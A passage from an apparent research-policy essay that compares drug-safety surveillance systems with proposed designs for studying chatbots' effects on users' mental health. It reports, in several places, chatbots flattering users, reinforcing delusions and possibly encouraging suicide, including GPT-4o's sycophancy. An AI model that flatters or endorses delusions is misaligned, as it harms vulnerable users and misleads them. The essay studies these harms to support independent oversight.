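| Insurer B | 450 / 300,000 | 150 / 100,000 |
| Both added together | 500 / 400,000 | 300 / 400,000 |

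The two drugs have the same rate within each insurer. But adding the columns makes the new drug look 67% more dangerous, because most of the people taking it belong to the insurer with the higher risk. The centre can avoid this mistake by comparing the drugs within each insurer and then averaging the comparisons, which requires only a few totals from each insurer.

Besides the Sentinel evidence, the FDA combined data from 91 placebo-controlled trials, which had 107,910 participants in total, and again found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. On 13 January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from the drugs' labels. According to the Sentinel Initiative, the request covered Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound.

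Each source made up for a weakness in the other. The trials used random assignment and asked about suicidal thoughts, but people in trials are often healthier than ordinary patients. The Sentinel study covered ordinary patients but relied on insurance claims, which include self-harm only if someone received treatment and a doctor recorded the cause. The claims would also miss suicidal thoughts that patients told nobody about.

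### Sentinel's planned replacement

At a meeting with drug companies in December 2025, the FDA (2025) reported that it had completed 784 analyses with its Sentinel system since 2016. Their results included 12 changes to drug labels and one product withdrawal. Before the FDA orders a company to do a safety study, it must consider whether Sentinel could answer the question instead. The companies expected this to happen more often as the system matured.

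The FDA now plans to abandon the distributed design. Under the plan for Sentinel 3.0, which the FDA (2025) presented to the companies in November 2025, all the data would move to a central platform, where FDA staff would analyse them directly. This would make puzzling results easier to investigate, because analysts could examine the underlying records instead of sending out another program. But it would also put a huge number of sensitive records in one place.

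The current Sentinel system still has funding. In March 2026 the FDA gave Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, which runs the system's operations centre, an 18-month contract worth up to $31.65 million, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts. The contract should end at about the same time as the current law authorizing the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, which help fund Sentinel. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the law expires in September 2027 and that Congress would have to pass a new one for the fees to continue.

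The FDA chooses most of the questions studied through Sentinel, although the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, describes it as a system to which "researchers can send queries" and cites it as a model for research on chats. The FDA doesn't hold the patient records, so it can't give outsiders access to them, though drug companies can use part of the network through a separate foundation. The FDA publishes Sentinel's programs and many of the results, so a university with its own patient records can rerun an analysis to check the FDA's work. But a researcher whose question doesn't interest the FDA has no right to use the network.

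### Europe's required studies and public register

The European Union can also require a company to study a medicine's safety after approval, in what is called a post-authorisation safety study. If the required study only observes patients in ordinary care, the company must submit its plan before starting. For a study in more than one EU country, the plan goes to a safety committee at the European Medicines Agency. The committee can object if the design would not answer the study's question, or if it thinks the study would serve to promote the drug.

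The second ground would be useful for chatbots too, because a company could give a million teenagers free access to its companion app and present this as a study of loneliness.

The company must normally submit its final report within a year of finishing data collection. For some medicines, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks its obligations up to 5% of its annual EU turnover, which can be far more than the $10 million maximum in the United States.

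Companies must also enter these studies in a public register, which since 2024 has been part of a catalogue run by the European Medicines Agency and national regulators. The agency publishes the study plan and a summary of the results, so anyone can see that a study exists and ask what happened to it. This is impossible with most of the research chatbot companies do on their own users. However, the register does not give outsiders the patient data.

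The agency has also had its own distributed network, DARWIN EU, since 2022. If the FDA goes ahead with Sentinel 3.0, the United States will give up the distributed design that Europe uses.

### Getting hold of the company's own trials

Insurers' records can't replace trial data, which companies usually hold. Two American projects help outsiders get these data. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began by arranging independent reviews of a Medtronic product that surgeons use to make bone grow. Medtronic gave Yale the trial data and paid for the work, but Yale chose the two outside teams. In 2013 both teams found that the product had little or no advantage over an ordinary bone graft, and said it might increase the risk of cancer.

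Since 2014, Johnson & Johnson has let the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project decide who can use its trial data. Researchers submit a plan and explain its scientific purpose. The company can advise on whether it has the data but can't turn down a request because it dislikes the question. YODA publishes the requests and has approved the large majority of them.

Vivli, a nonprofit that opened its platform in 2018, shares data from trials run by many companies and universities. The organisation that supplied the data may review requests itself or leave the decision to an independent panel, so researchers' chances depend partly on whose data they want. Most requests that reach a decision succeed, but some researchers give up before then or ask for data that the organisation can't supply.

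Both projects generally require researchers to work on a secure platform, and both forbid attempts to identify patients. Researchers are expected to publish their results, and the company may see a paper before publication but cannot block it. An arrangement like YODA's would have helped with VIGOR, because outsiders with the full data could have counted the heart attacks themselves.

Shared trial data can answer only questions about what the trial measured. Researchers could learn little about loneliness from a chatbot company's A/B tests, for instance, unless the company had asked users about it.

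### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Drugs are easier to study than chatbots in three ways. A Vioxx tablet had the same composition in 1999 and in 2004, but a chatbot can change several times in a month under the same name. A tablet also has a dose in milligrams, but chatbot use has no equivalent unit. Researchers can count the minutes someone spends with a chatbot, but ten minutes of help with a spreadsheet is not the same dose as ten minutes of conversation about suicide. Finally, every prescription drug in the United States has a code that identifies its maker, strength and form, so an insurer that receives the code knows exactly what the patient bought. Insurers receive no such record when someone uses ChatGPT.

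With chat logs that named the exact version of the chatbot, researchers would have a better record of exposure than almost any in medicine. Chat logs record every use to the second, along with what the person wrote and what the chatbot replied. A pharmacy record shows that someone collected a drug, but not whether they took it. When Graham's team checked Kaiser's records, they found some people taking two 25 mg tablets a day and others taking half of a 50 mg tablet.

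The effects of chatbots are harder to find in medical records than those of drugs. People who have a heart attack usually go to hospital, where a doctor records it under a standard code, and laboratory tests confirmed 87% of the heart attacks in Graham's study. Medical records could reveal some psychiatric emergencies and suicide attempts among chatbot users, but they rarely capture loneliness, and researchers would still have to question people about most effects on wellbeing.

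Even for psychiatric emergencies, no single organisation has all the necessary information. Kaiser had records of both who took Vioxx and who had a heart attack. OpenAI has records of who uses ChatGPT, and hospitals and insurers have records of who has had a psychiatric emergency, but no common account number links them. OpenAI also makes the product, whereas Merck, which made Vioxx, did not hold the records of who took it.

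The biggest difference between drugs and chatbots is that a company can't sell a new prescription drug until a regulator approves it. The regulator can make a study a condition of approval, and the company has a strong reason to accept because it may have already spent years and a great deal of money on the drug. Nobody has to approve a general-purpose chatbot, so no regulator has a similar chance to ask for a study.

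Requiring approval for every chatbot would be hard to justify. Drug trials take years, and by the time a chatbot had passed a similar trial, its maker would want to replace it. But lawmakers could allow regulators to order studies after release without requiring approval first. These orders would need another penalty, such as a large fine, because a company would have no licence to lose.

### The FDA and AI therapists

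American law may class a chatbot as a medical device, depending on the purpose for which a company sells it. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would fall under the FDA's rules. ChatGPT is sold as a general assistant, so it largely falls outside them, even if far more people with depression talk to it. *Paranoid Android*, a review by the law firm AGG, discusses whether apps that fall in between, such as chatbots marketed for coaching or emotional support, should count as devices.

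On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers how it should judge mental health devices built on generative AI. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, which are the products most people use.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of an imaginary chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The committee saw possible benefits, such as earlier help for people in rural areas, as well as risks from false statements and missed warning signs. It wanted companies to keep gathering evidence after release, including how much patients used the device and how their symptoms changed over time, and to make sure that a device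 didn't drift away from its intended use.

The advisers were more cautious about a version that would be available without a prescription and would diagnose and treat people without a doctor. They called for high-quality trials run by independent investigators over a substantial period. For children and teenagers, they wanted large, well-controlled trials run by specialists. Most existing research on chatbots would fall well short of these standards.

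They also doubted that people on a waiting list make a good comparison group. A waiting list would be a cheap way to improve on Slingshot's study of Ash, but people who know they are missing out may feel worse as a result, making the chatbot look more effective than it is. Giving the comparison group a different activity, as Guingrich and Graziano did with word games, reduces this problem.

The committee only gives advice, and the FDA does not appear to have turned that advice into rules. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) described the agency as just beginning to develop a framework for these products. In June 2026 the FDA page on the committee still listed the November meeting as its most recent. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device to treat a mental health condition, so it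 has had no approval to attach a study to.

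## Arrangements that could work for chatbots

Researchers have tried many ways to study products that companies control. The table compares nine of them on the points that matter most to an outcome study.

| Arrangement | Who holds exposure data | Who holds outcomes | Consent | Version record | Right to publish | Can anyone compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donated chats | Users, then researchers | Researchers | Each user | Model name and time, for ChatGPT | Researchers decide | EU users can demand their own data |
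| OpenAI and MIT trial | OpenAI and MIT | OpenAI and MIT | Each participant | OpenAI has it | Not stated | No |
| Company telemetry | Company | Usually nobody | Terms of service | Company has it | Company decides | Courts and regulators, in particular cases |
| Oxford trial of an open-weight model | Researchers | Researchers | Each participant | Complete | Researchers decide | Not needed |
| 2020 election studies | Facebook | Facebook and academics | Each participant in the experiments | Incomplete | Academics had the final say | No |
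| Instagram pilot | Meta | Researchers | Each participant, plus a parent for teenagers | None | Promised before the results | No |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Company | Researchers must collect them | Not always needed | Researchers can request it | Researchers must publish | Yes, a national regulator |
| Sentinel | Insurers and other health organisations | The same organisations | Nobody asks each patient | Exact drug code | FDA decides | No, but drug makers can't block a study |
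| Johnson & Johnson trials, through Yale | Johnson & Johnson | Johnson & Johnson | Each trial participant | Drug and dose | Company can't block a paper | No |

In the cases that went best, someone other than the product's maker held at least half of the data. Insurers held the records that exposed Vioxx, and the researchers in the Instagram pilot keep the survey answers they collect. It also helps to settle publication rights before anyone knows the results, when a company has the least reason to fight over them. The researchers with the clearest findings knew exactly what each person had received, such as a 25 mg tablet or a chatbot set to be warm. Nobody has yet managed all three for a chatbot that the public uses.

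In August 2026 the Center for Humane Technology proposed that AI companies build a shared system for answering researchers' queries, or that users donate their chats on a much larger scale. The Center advised the lawyers for Adam Raine's family, so it isn't neutral about whether chatbots do harm, but the case for better data doesn't depend on who wins the family's lawsuit. The Center wants transcripts that follow the same anonymised person over many sessions, and a way to connect them to information such as loneliness scores. The scores are hard to get because neither company logs nor donated chats contain them, so three of the four designs below include surveys that ask people how they are. The fourth runs one analysis on several companies' logs and can measure only what is in the chats.

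### A standing panel of users

A standing panel is a group of people who agree to answer surveys for years, whatever question comes up next. It would work like this:

1. Researchers recruit adults by several routes, including some who don't use chatbots, and ask separately for consent to surveys, chat exports and links to health records.
2. Every two months, members answer validated questionnaires on loneliness, depression and time spent with other people.
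3. Members export their chats at the start and end of each year, after deleting anything they don't want to share. They export more often from services that may close an account without warning.
4. The chats go into a secure data environment, where other researchers can apply to use them.

The panel would need chats from more than one company. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that 76.5% of the people who gave them ChatGPT histories also used another AI service more than once a month. If the panel collected only ChatGPT chats, someone who moved their late-night conversations to Claude would appear to have stopped having them.

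It should also keep surveying people who give up chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who returned to the study after a year no longer used chatbots. They may have stopped because they felt better or because the chatbot had made them feel worse, and either would be worth knowing.

The panel's main advantage is that it would already be running when something happened. If OpenAI retired a popular model with two weeks' notice, researchers would have months of earlier answers from the people who relied on it. They could also run trials inside the panel, for example by paying a randomly chosen half of the willing members to stop using chatbots for six weeks. With 5,000 people in each half, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, the size of the effect in Facebook's 2020 study.

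The researchers need willing members, an ethics committee's approval and a funder who will commit for several years, but they do not need any company's agreement. The panel would still be too small to study rare emergencies. Because its members would be volunteers, researchers also could not use it to determine how common a problem is among all users.

### How many people the panel must recruit

Zhang and colleagues obtained chats from 21% of the Character.AI users they surveyed, and the later two-wave study of the same platform kept 37% of its participants for a year. If a panel did no better, ending with 10,000 complete records would mean starting with

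10,000 / (0.21 × 0.37) ≈ 129,000 people

Prolific could not supply them. According to Sehgal and colleagues, it has about 168,000 active participants in the United States, Britain and Canada combined. About 63% of those they surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly, which suggests a pool of roughly 106,000 weekly users.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that people who share their chats drop out as often as everyone else. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories to an earlier study for a different set of records, and 425 (55%) agreed. Replacing 37% with 55% lowers the starting number to about 87,000.

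Keeping participants' contact details would help more. In the two-wave Character.AI study, 92% of the people the researchers could still reach took part again. Researchers who had every participant's email address and phone number could reasonably hope to keep 80% of a panel for a year.

More people might share their chats if they could look through them first. In *Me Among Us* (2026), students explored their own calendar data before deciding whether to donate it, and 62.5% donated it. A panel collecting chats would probably get a lower share, because a year of chats is much more private than a calendar with the names, places and event titles removed, and because students may have felt some pressure to help researchers at their own university. But the panel could ask people again after they decline, since ChatGPT's export contains a person's whole saved history. Someone who says no in January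 and yes in December may still provide the full year.

If these changes raised the share who give chats to 40% and the share who stay to 80%, the panel could start with about 31,000 people.

Starting with 31,000 people instead of 129,000 would also cut payments to participants by about half, from about $1.7 million to about $850,000. These estimates use the rates Zhang and colleagues paid, $4 for a survey and $20 for chats. They assume seven surveys and two exports over the year, with follow-up only for people who shared chats at the start. With the larger panel, about $1 million would go to people who never completed a record. With the smaller one, only about $170,000 would go to people who dropped out or declined. Staff, recruitment fees and secure computing would add a good deal, but a large research funder could still afford the total.

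UK Biobank, which the Center for Humane Technology points to, is a precedent for recruiting on a much larger scale. It follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers anywhere in the world use the data. It sent about nine million invitations to find these volunteers, and those who accepted were healthier than the average Briton. The data are therefore poor for estimating how common diseases are in Britain, but still excellent for studying what precedes them.

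Panel members might also use ChatGPT to fill in the surveys. Sehgal and colleagues found that people had done this in 1% of the Prolific tasks they examined, and that heavy users were more likely to do it. The problem is small for now, and researchers could often detect it because the questionnaire would appear in the exported chats.

### Why removing names is not enough

A year of chats can identify its owner without containing a name. Suppose that in a city of 500,000 people, one in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 200 grew up in Portugal. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit all three is

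500,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/200 = 0.5

so a log that mentions all three probably belongs to the only person who fits. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates this kind of risk with 1,057 complete ChatGPT histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The collection is also a reminder that researchers can recruit donors well beyond the United States and Europe.

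One protection is to destroy the link between the donor and the data. In the study described in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers stored donors' email addresses separately and scrambled them irreversibly after paying the donors. Donors could not have their histories deleted after that, because the researchers no longer knew whose was whose. A panel can't work this way because it has to match each new survey to the right chats. Instead, a separate organisation should keep the names, and researchers should see only code numbers in their place.

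The panel should probably collect text but not images. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, warns that some users generate illegal sexual images with AI and that researchers who received them could face serious legal liability.

### A research opt-in inside the product

Nicholas also suggested that chatbots include an option called "Share your data with researchers". A switch hidden in the settings would mostly attract enthusiasts, so the company should put the question to people chosen at random:

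1. The company shows an invitation to a random sample of adult users. Anyone interested goes to the website of a university or public body, which explains the study and asks for consent.
2. The public body gives each participant a code, sends the surveys and keeps the answers, which the company never sees.
3. The company labels participants' chats with the same code and sends them to a secure data environment, along with the exact version behind every reply.
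4. The public body holds the key that joins the two datasets. Approved researchers analyse the joined data there, and take away only results.
5. The company supplies totals for everyone it invited, such as their average hours of use, so that researchers can see how those who accepted differ from those who didn't.

This arrangement resembles the Instagram pilot, but with the text of the conversations, a version record and permission that lasts a year. Researchers could use it to study almost every question they could study with a panel, with far more participants. Studying rare psychiatric emergencies might take two groups of 78,000 people. If only 2% of the people invited joined and stayed for a year, the company would have to invite 7.8 million, or 0.65% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users.

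Recruitment would cost very little, because the company can reach its users for free. The money would go towards building the transfer system and paying for the computing power to analyse so much text in a secure place. The public body would also need staff to answer participants' questions and respond to signs of danger.

Some users won't trust an invitation that appears inside the product they are supposed to help investigate. Asking for consent separately on the university's own site should help, and so should a monthly reminder of how to leave the study. Other users may learn from the invitation that strangers could read their chats, and stop confiding in the chatbot even if they decline. Researchers can measure part of this effect by asking participants to also share chats from before the invitation, and checking whether they became more guarded afterwards.

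Both the company and the public body running the study must agree to this design. In the EU, a regulator may be able to order OpenAI to hand over participants' records under Article 40(4), but that article gives the regulator no clear power to make OpenAI show anyone an invitation in ChatGPT.

### What health records can add

People in a crisis are the least likely to fill in a survey. Their health records may show what happened to them, so linking these records to chat logs would be useful. Two Danish studies give an idea of how well this might work.

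Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region, covering September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found these words in 181 of more than ten million notes, concerning 126 patients. Two of the researchers read all 181 notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, most often by reinforcing delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that might have helped, for instance to feel less lonely.

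The records were good at showing who was ill, but only 126 patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. If one patient in five had used one, that would be about 10,800 people, and the search would have found about 1% of them. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use, so they presumably recorded it when a patient brought it up or when it seemed to matter. The 38 cases therefore can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

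Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded, though the same must be true of patients whom chatbots helped. Aarhus University says the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

An American search had similar trouble. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center up to April 2026 and identifies 73 patients with psychosis whose notes referred to AI. Raters decided that 28 had "AI psychosis", and 17 of those were having their first psychotic episode. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot, so counting keywords alone would have overstated the number of users. Most of the 28 cases of AI psychosis came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's flattery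 might be the reason, but by then many more people were using ChatGPT and more doctors had heard of the problem.

The second Danish study linked survey answers about ChatGPT to the country's nationwide registers. It was about public opinion of AI in healthcare, not harm, but it shows that such a link is feasible. Researchers could use chat logs instead of survey answers, which would give them records of both actual exposure and illness.

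Denmark would be a good place to try linking chats to health records, because each resident has a personal number used across their health records and EU law entitles them to a copy of their chats. The Danish psychiatric researchers had legal permission to search patients' notes without asking them. Linking hospital notes to private conversations is much more intrusive, so researchers should do it only with explicit consent. They should also follow the Danish team in not publishing any count below five, since people in such small groups can be identifiable.

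Linkage would be more useful for the opt-in than for the panel. If one person in 1,000 has a psychiatric emergency each year, a panel of 10,000 would include about ten cases a year, too few to learn much from.

### One question for several companies

The Center for Humane Technology's first proposal is close to Sentinel, in which the analysis travels to the data and only results come back. Part of its appeal is that a company may be readier to take part if its competitors do too. Applied to chatbots, it might go like this:

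1. The companies and an independent centre agree on a common format, including what counts as one conversation and how to record the model version.
2. The centre writes the analysis and chooses an open-weight model to classify the chats, so that every company uses the same one.
3. Each company first runs the analysis on a few thousand test conversations that clinicians have already labelled, which shows the centre how often the classifier is wrong.
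4. The companies run it on their own logs and return totals, broken down by version, week and type of user.
5. The centre publishes the results for all the companies on the same day.

A common method would allow the first fair comparison between companies, because OpenAI currently counts users, Anthropic counts conversations, and each uses its own definitions. Researchers could see whether Claude endorses delusions more often than ChatGPT, or whether an update made Gemini more flattering.

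The totals wouldn't show whether anyone was better or worse off. They would also be hard to add up, because many people use several chatbots. If three companies each reported 100,000 users with signs of delusion, the number of different people could be anywhere from 100,000 to 300,000. To follow people across services, the centre would need their consent and a code that every company recognised, so this design would be much more useful once the opt-in existed.

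The comparison with Sentinel is also imperfect because the insurers that answer its queries don't make the drugs, whereas each chatbot company would be reporting on its own product. An outsider would need a second source to notice missing users, as Giglietto did with Facebook's data, and the panel could provide one. If 3,000 of its members let OpenAI run the analysis on their accounts as a separate group, the centre could compare the result with its own analysis of the same people's exported chats. An auditor would still have to check that the company had treated everyone else's chats in the same way.

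A large set of raw chat logs could help a rival copy a company's product, which gives companies a serious reason, besides their users' privacy, not to share logs with outsiders. Nicholas gives the example of researchers who trained a model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They reported that it reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance and cost $300 to train. Trade secrecy is a weak objection to this design because a rival could not copy a product from weekly totals.

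The centre could accept questions from anyone, because people who propose a question would see only the published totals. That would include journalists and civil society groups, who are shut out if access depends on a university ethics committee, as Lukito, Matias and Gilbert (2023) point out in *Enabling Independent Research Without Unleashing Ethics Disasters*. The centre would still need its own ethics review, since publishing even a total can embarrass a small group.

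The main difficulties are agreeing on the format, which could take years, and providing the computing needed to classify millions of conversations. Each company also has to consent to take part. A company that refused would be conspicuous, which might give companies some reason to join.

### Feature releases that outsiders evaluate

Companies already release many features to some users before others. With a little planning, each of these releases could be a randomised trial:

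1. A few weeks before a release, the company tells an independent team what will change. The team keeps this confidential until the launch.
2. The team registers which outcomes it will measure and for how long.
3. The company chooses at random a small group of users who will get the feature three months late.
4. The team surveys that group and an equally large group who got the feature on time, both before the release and at the end.
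5. The team publishes the results whatever they are.

To detect a change in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations from a feature, the team would need about 6,300 people in each group. If 5% of those invited answered both surveys, it would have to invite about 250,000 people, or 0.02% of ChatGPT's users. Everyone else would get the feature on the usual schedule. The surveys are the main expense, and a team that had already built the opt-in could reuse most of it.

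This is the only one of the four designs that would routinely show cause and effect in the product people actually use. It would have suited ChatGPT's automatic memory or a new voice, for instance. It can't show whether using ChatGPT at all is good for people, because both groups use it. Three months may also be too short for some harms to appear.

Withholding some features for the sake of research would be wrong. For example, if a company learns that its chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, it should give everyone the fix at once. The design is best for changes whose effect is in real doubt. An outside safety board should also be able to end a trial early, as happened with the last trial of Vioxx.

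A company would have to accept that independent researchers might find harm in a new feature it had just advertised. In return, it would learn about harms that its own tests are bad at detecting. In OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025, for example, users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

### Registers and the right to publish

All four designs would work better with a public register of version changes, containing the dates and codes described earlier. Until companies provide one, researchers could compile and share their own from release notes and regular tests of each chatbot. This register would miss unannounced changes to some users' accounts, but it would save each team from having to reconstruct the same history.

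Researchers, and companies that study their own users' wellbeing, should also register each study and its main outcome before it begins. If a company ran 20 studies of a product that had no effect on users, it could expect one to show a significant effect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Publishing only that study would be misleading, and so would publishing only the studies that made the product look good. With a register, anyone could see that 20 studies had started and ask about the unpublished ones.

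The contract should give researchers the right to publish. The company may reasonably have 30 days to check a paper for personal information or security problems, but it shouldn't be able to stop publication or demand a different conclusion.

Lawyers will use the results in court regardless of the contract's terms. People suing a company might cite a small average harm as proof that its chatbot caused one person's death, and the company might cite a small average effect as proof that the chatbot could not have caused it. Both would be wrong, since an average is weak evidence about any one person. Researchers can at least make such misuse harder by stating in their papers how large a harm the study could have missed and whether it could have detected harm to a small group.

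Participants need stronger protection than careful publication can provide. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health can issue a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally bars researchers from giving identifiable data to a court without the participant's consent. Any American panel that holds people's chats should get one before it starts collecting them.

### The Health Effects Institute

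Companies could pay for much of this without choosing the researchers. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980. The car industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set it up when neither believed the other's science on exhaust fumes, and each has traditionally paid about half its core budget. Its first chairman, the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, was hard to accuse of working for the car makers.

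An independent board governs the institute, and a research committee of outside scientists, not the sponsors, chooses and oversees the projects. When a project ends, a review committee that had no part in choosing it examines the report. The institute then publishes the report with the review committee's commentary, even if a sponsor dislikes the findings.

Its best-known test came in the late 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this work when it proposed stricter limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

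Harvard instead gave the institute's chosen team access to the data. The team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, checked the records against the original questionnaires and reanalysed the data in many other ways. In 2000 it reported nearly the same result. Critics could still argue about what the limits should be, but it became much harder to claim that the finding was mistaken or made up.

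A similar institute for chatbots could run the panel, hold the key for the opt-in and commission the evaluations of new features. If four companies each paid $5 million a year, the amount OpenAI offered once for its programme on teenagers, the institute's annual budget would be $20 million. Companies should commit for at least five years, so that none could leave in response to a bad result.

The car makers, however, paid their half partly because American law made them responsible for showing that their emissions controls were safe. A government agency paid the other half. Chatbot companies are under no similar pressure in most countries, and an institute that depended entirely on them might grow cautious. Governments or charitable foundations should therefore match the companies' money.

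### Where to start

The panel should come first because it can start now. It needs money and an ethics committee's approval, but no company's consent and no new law. Even a pilot with 1,000 complete records would show whether 40% of people will share their chats and whether 80% will stay in it. Researchers can also start registering their studies and keeping a shared list of version changes now.

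The opt-in is the most valuable of the designs that need a company's consent, because it links logs to outcomes for many people and outsiders could use the same system to evaluate new features. A single company could build it without waiting for its rivals. Evaluating feature releases ranks second, since it adds little cost once the opt-in exists. Distributed queries rank last because they require the most cooperation and don't measure outcomes by themselves, but a trial with two companies and one question would still be worth attempting.

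If companies refuse, studies that go beyond the panel will require a law. European researchers can start by using Article 40(4) to request data that the panel's exports lack, such as exact model versions. But no regulator appears to have a clear power to make a chatbot company invite its users into a study or delay a feature for some of them. Lawmakers could grant that power when there is already evidence of a serious risk, as American law does for medicines. They should improve on that law by having the company pay for the study but letting someone else choose who conducts it.
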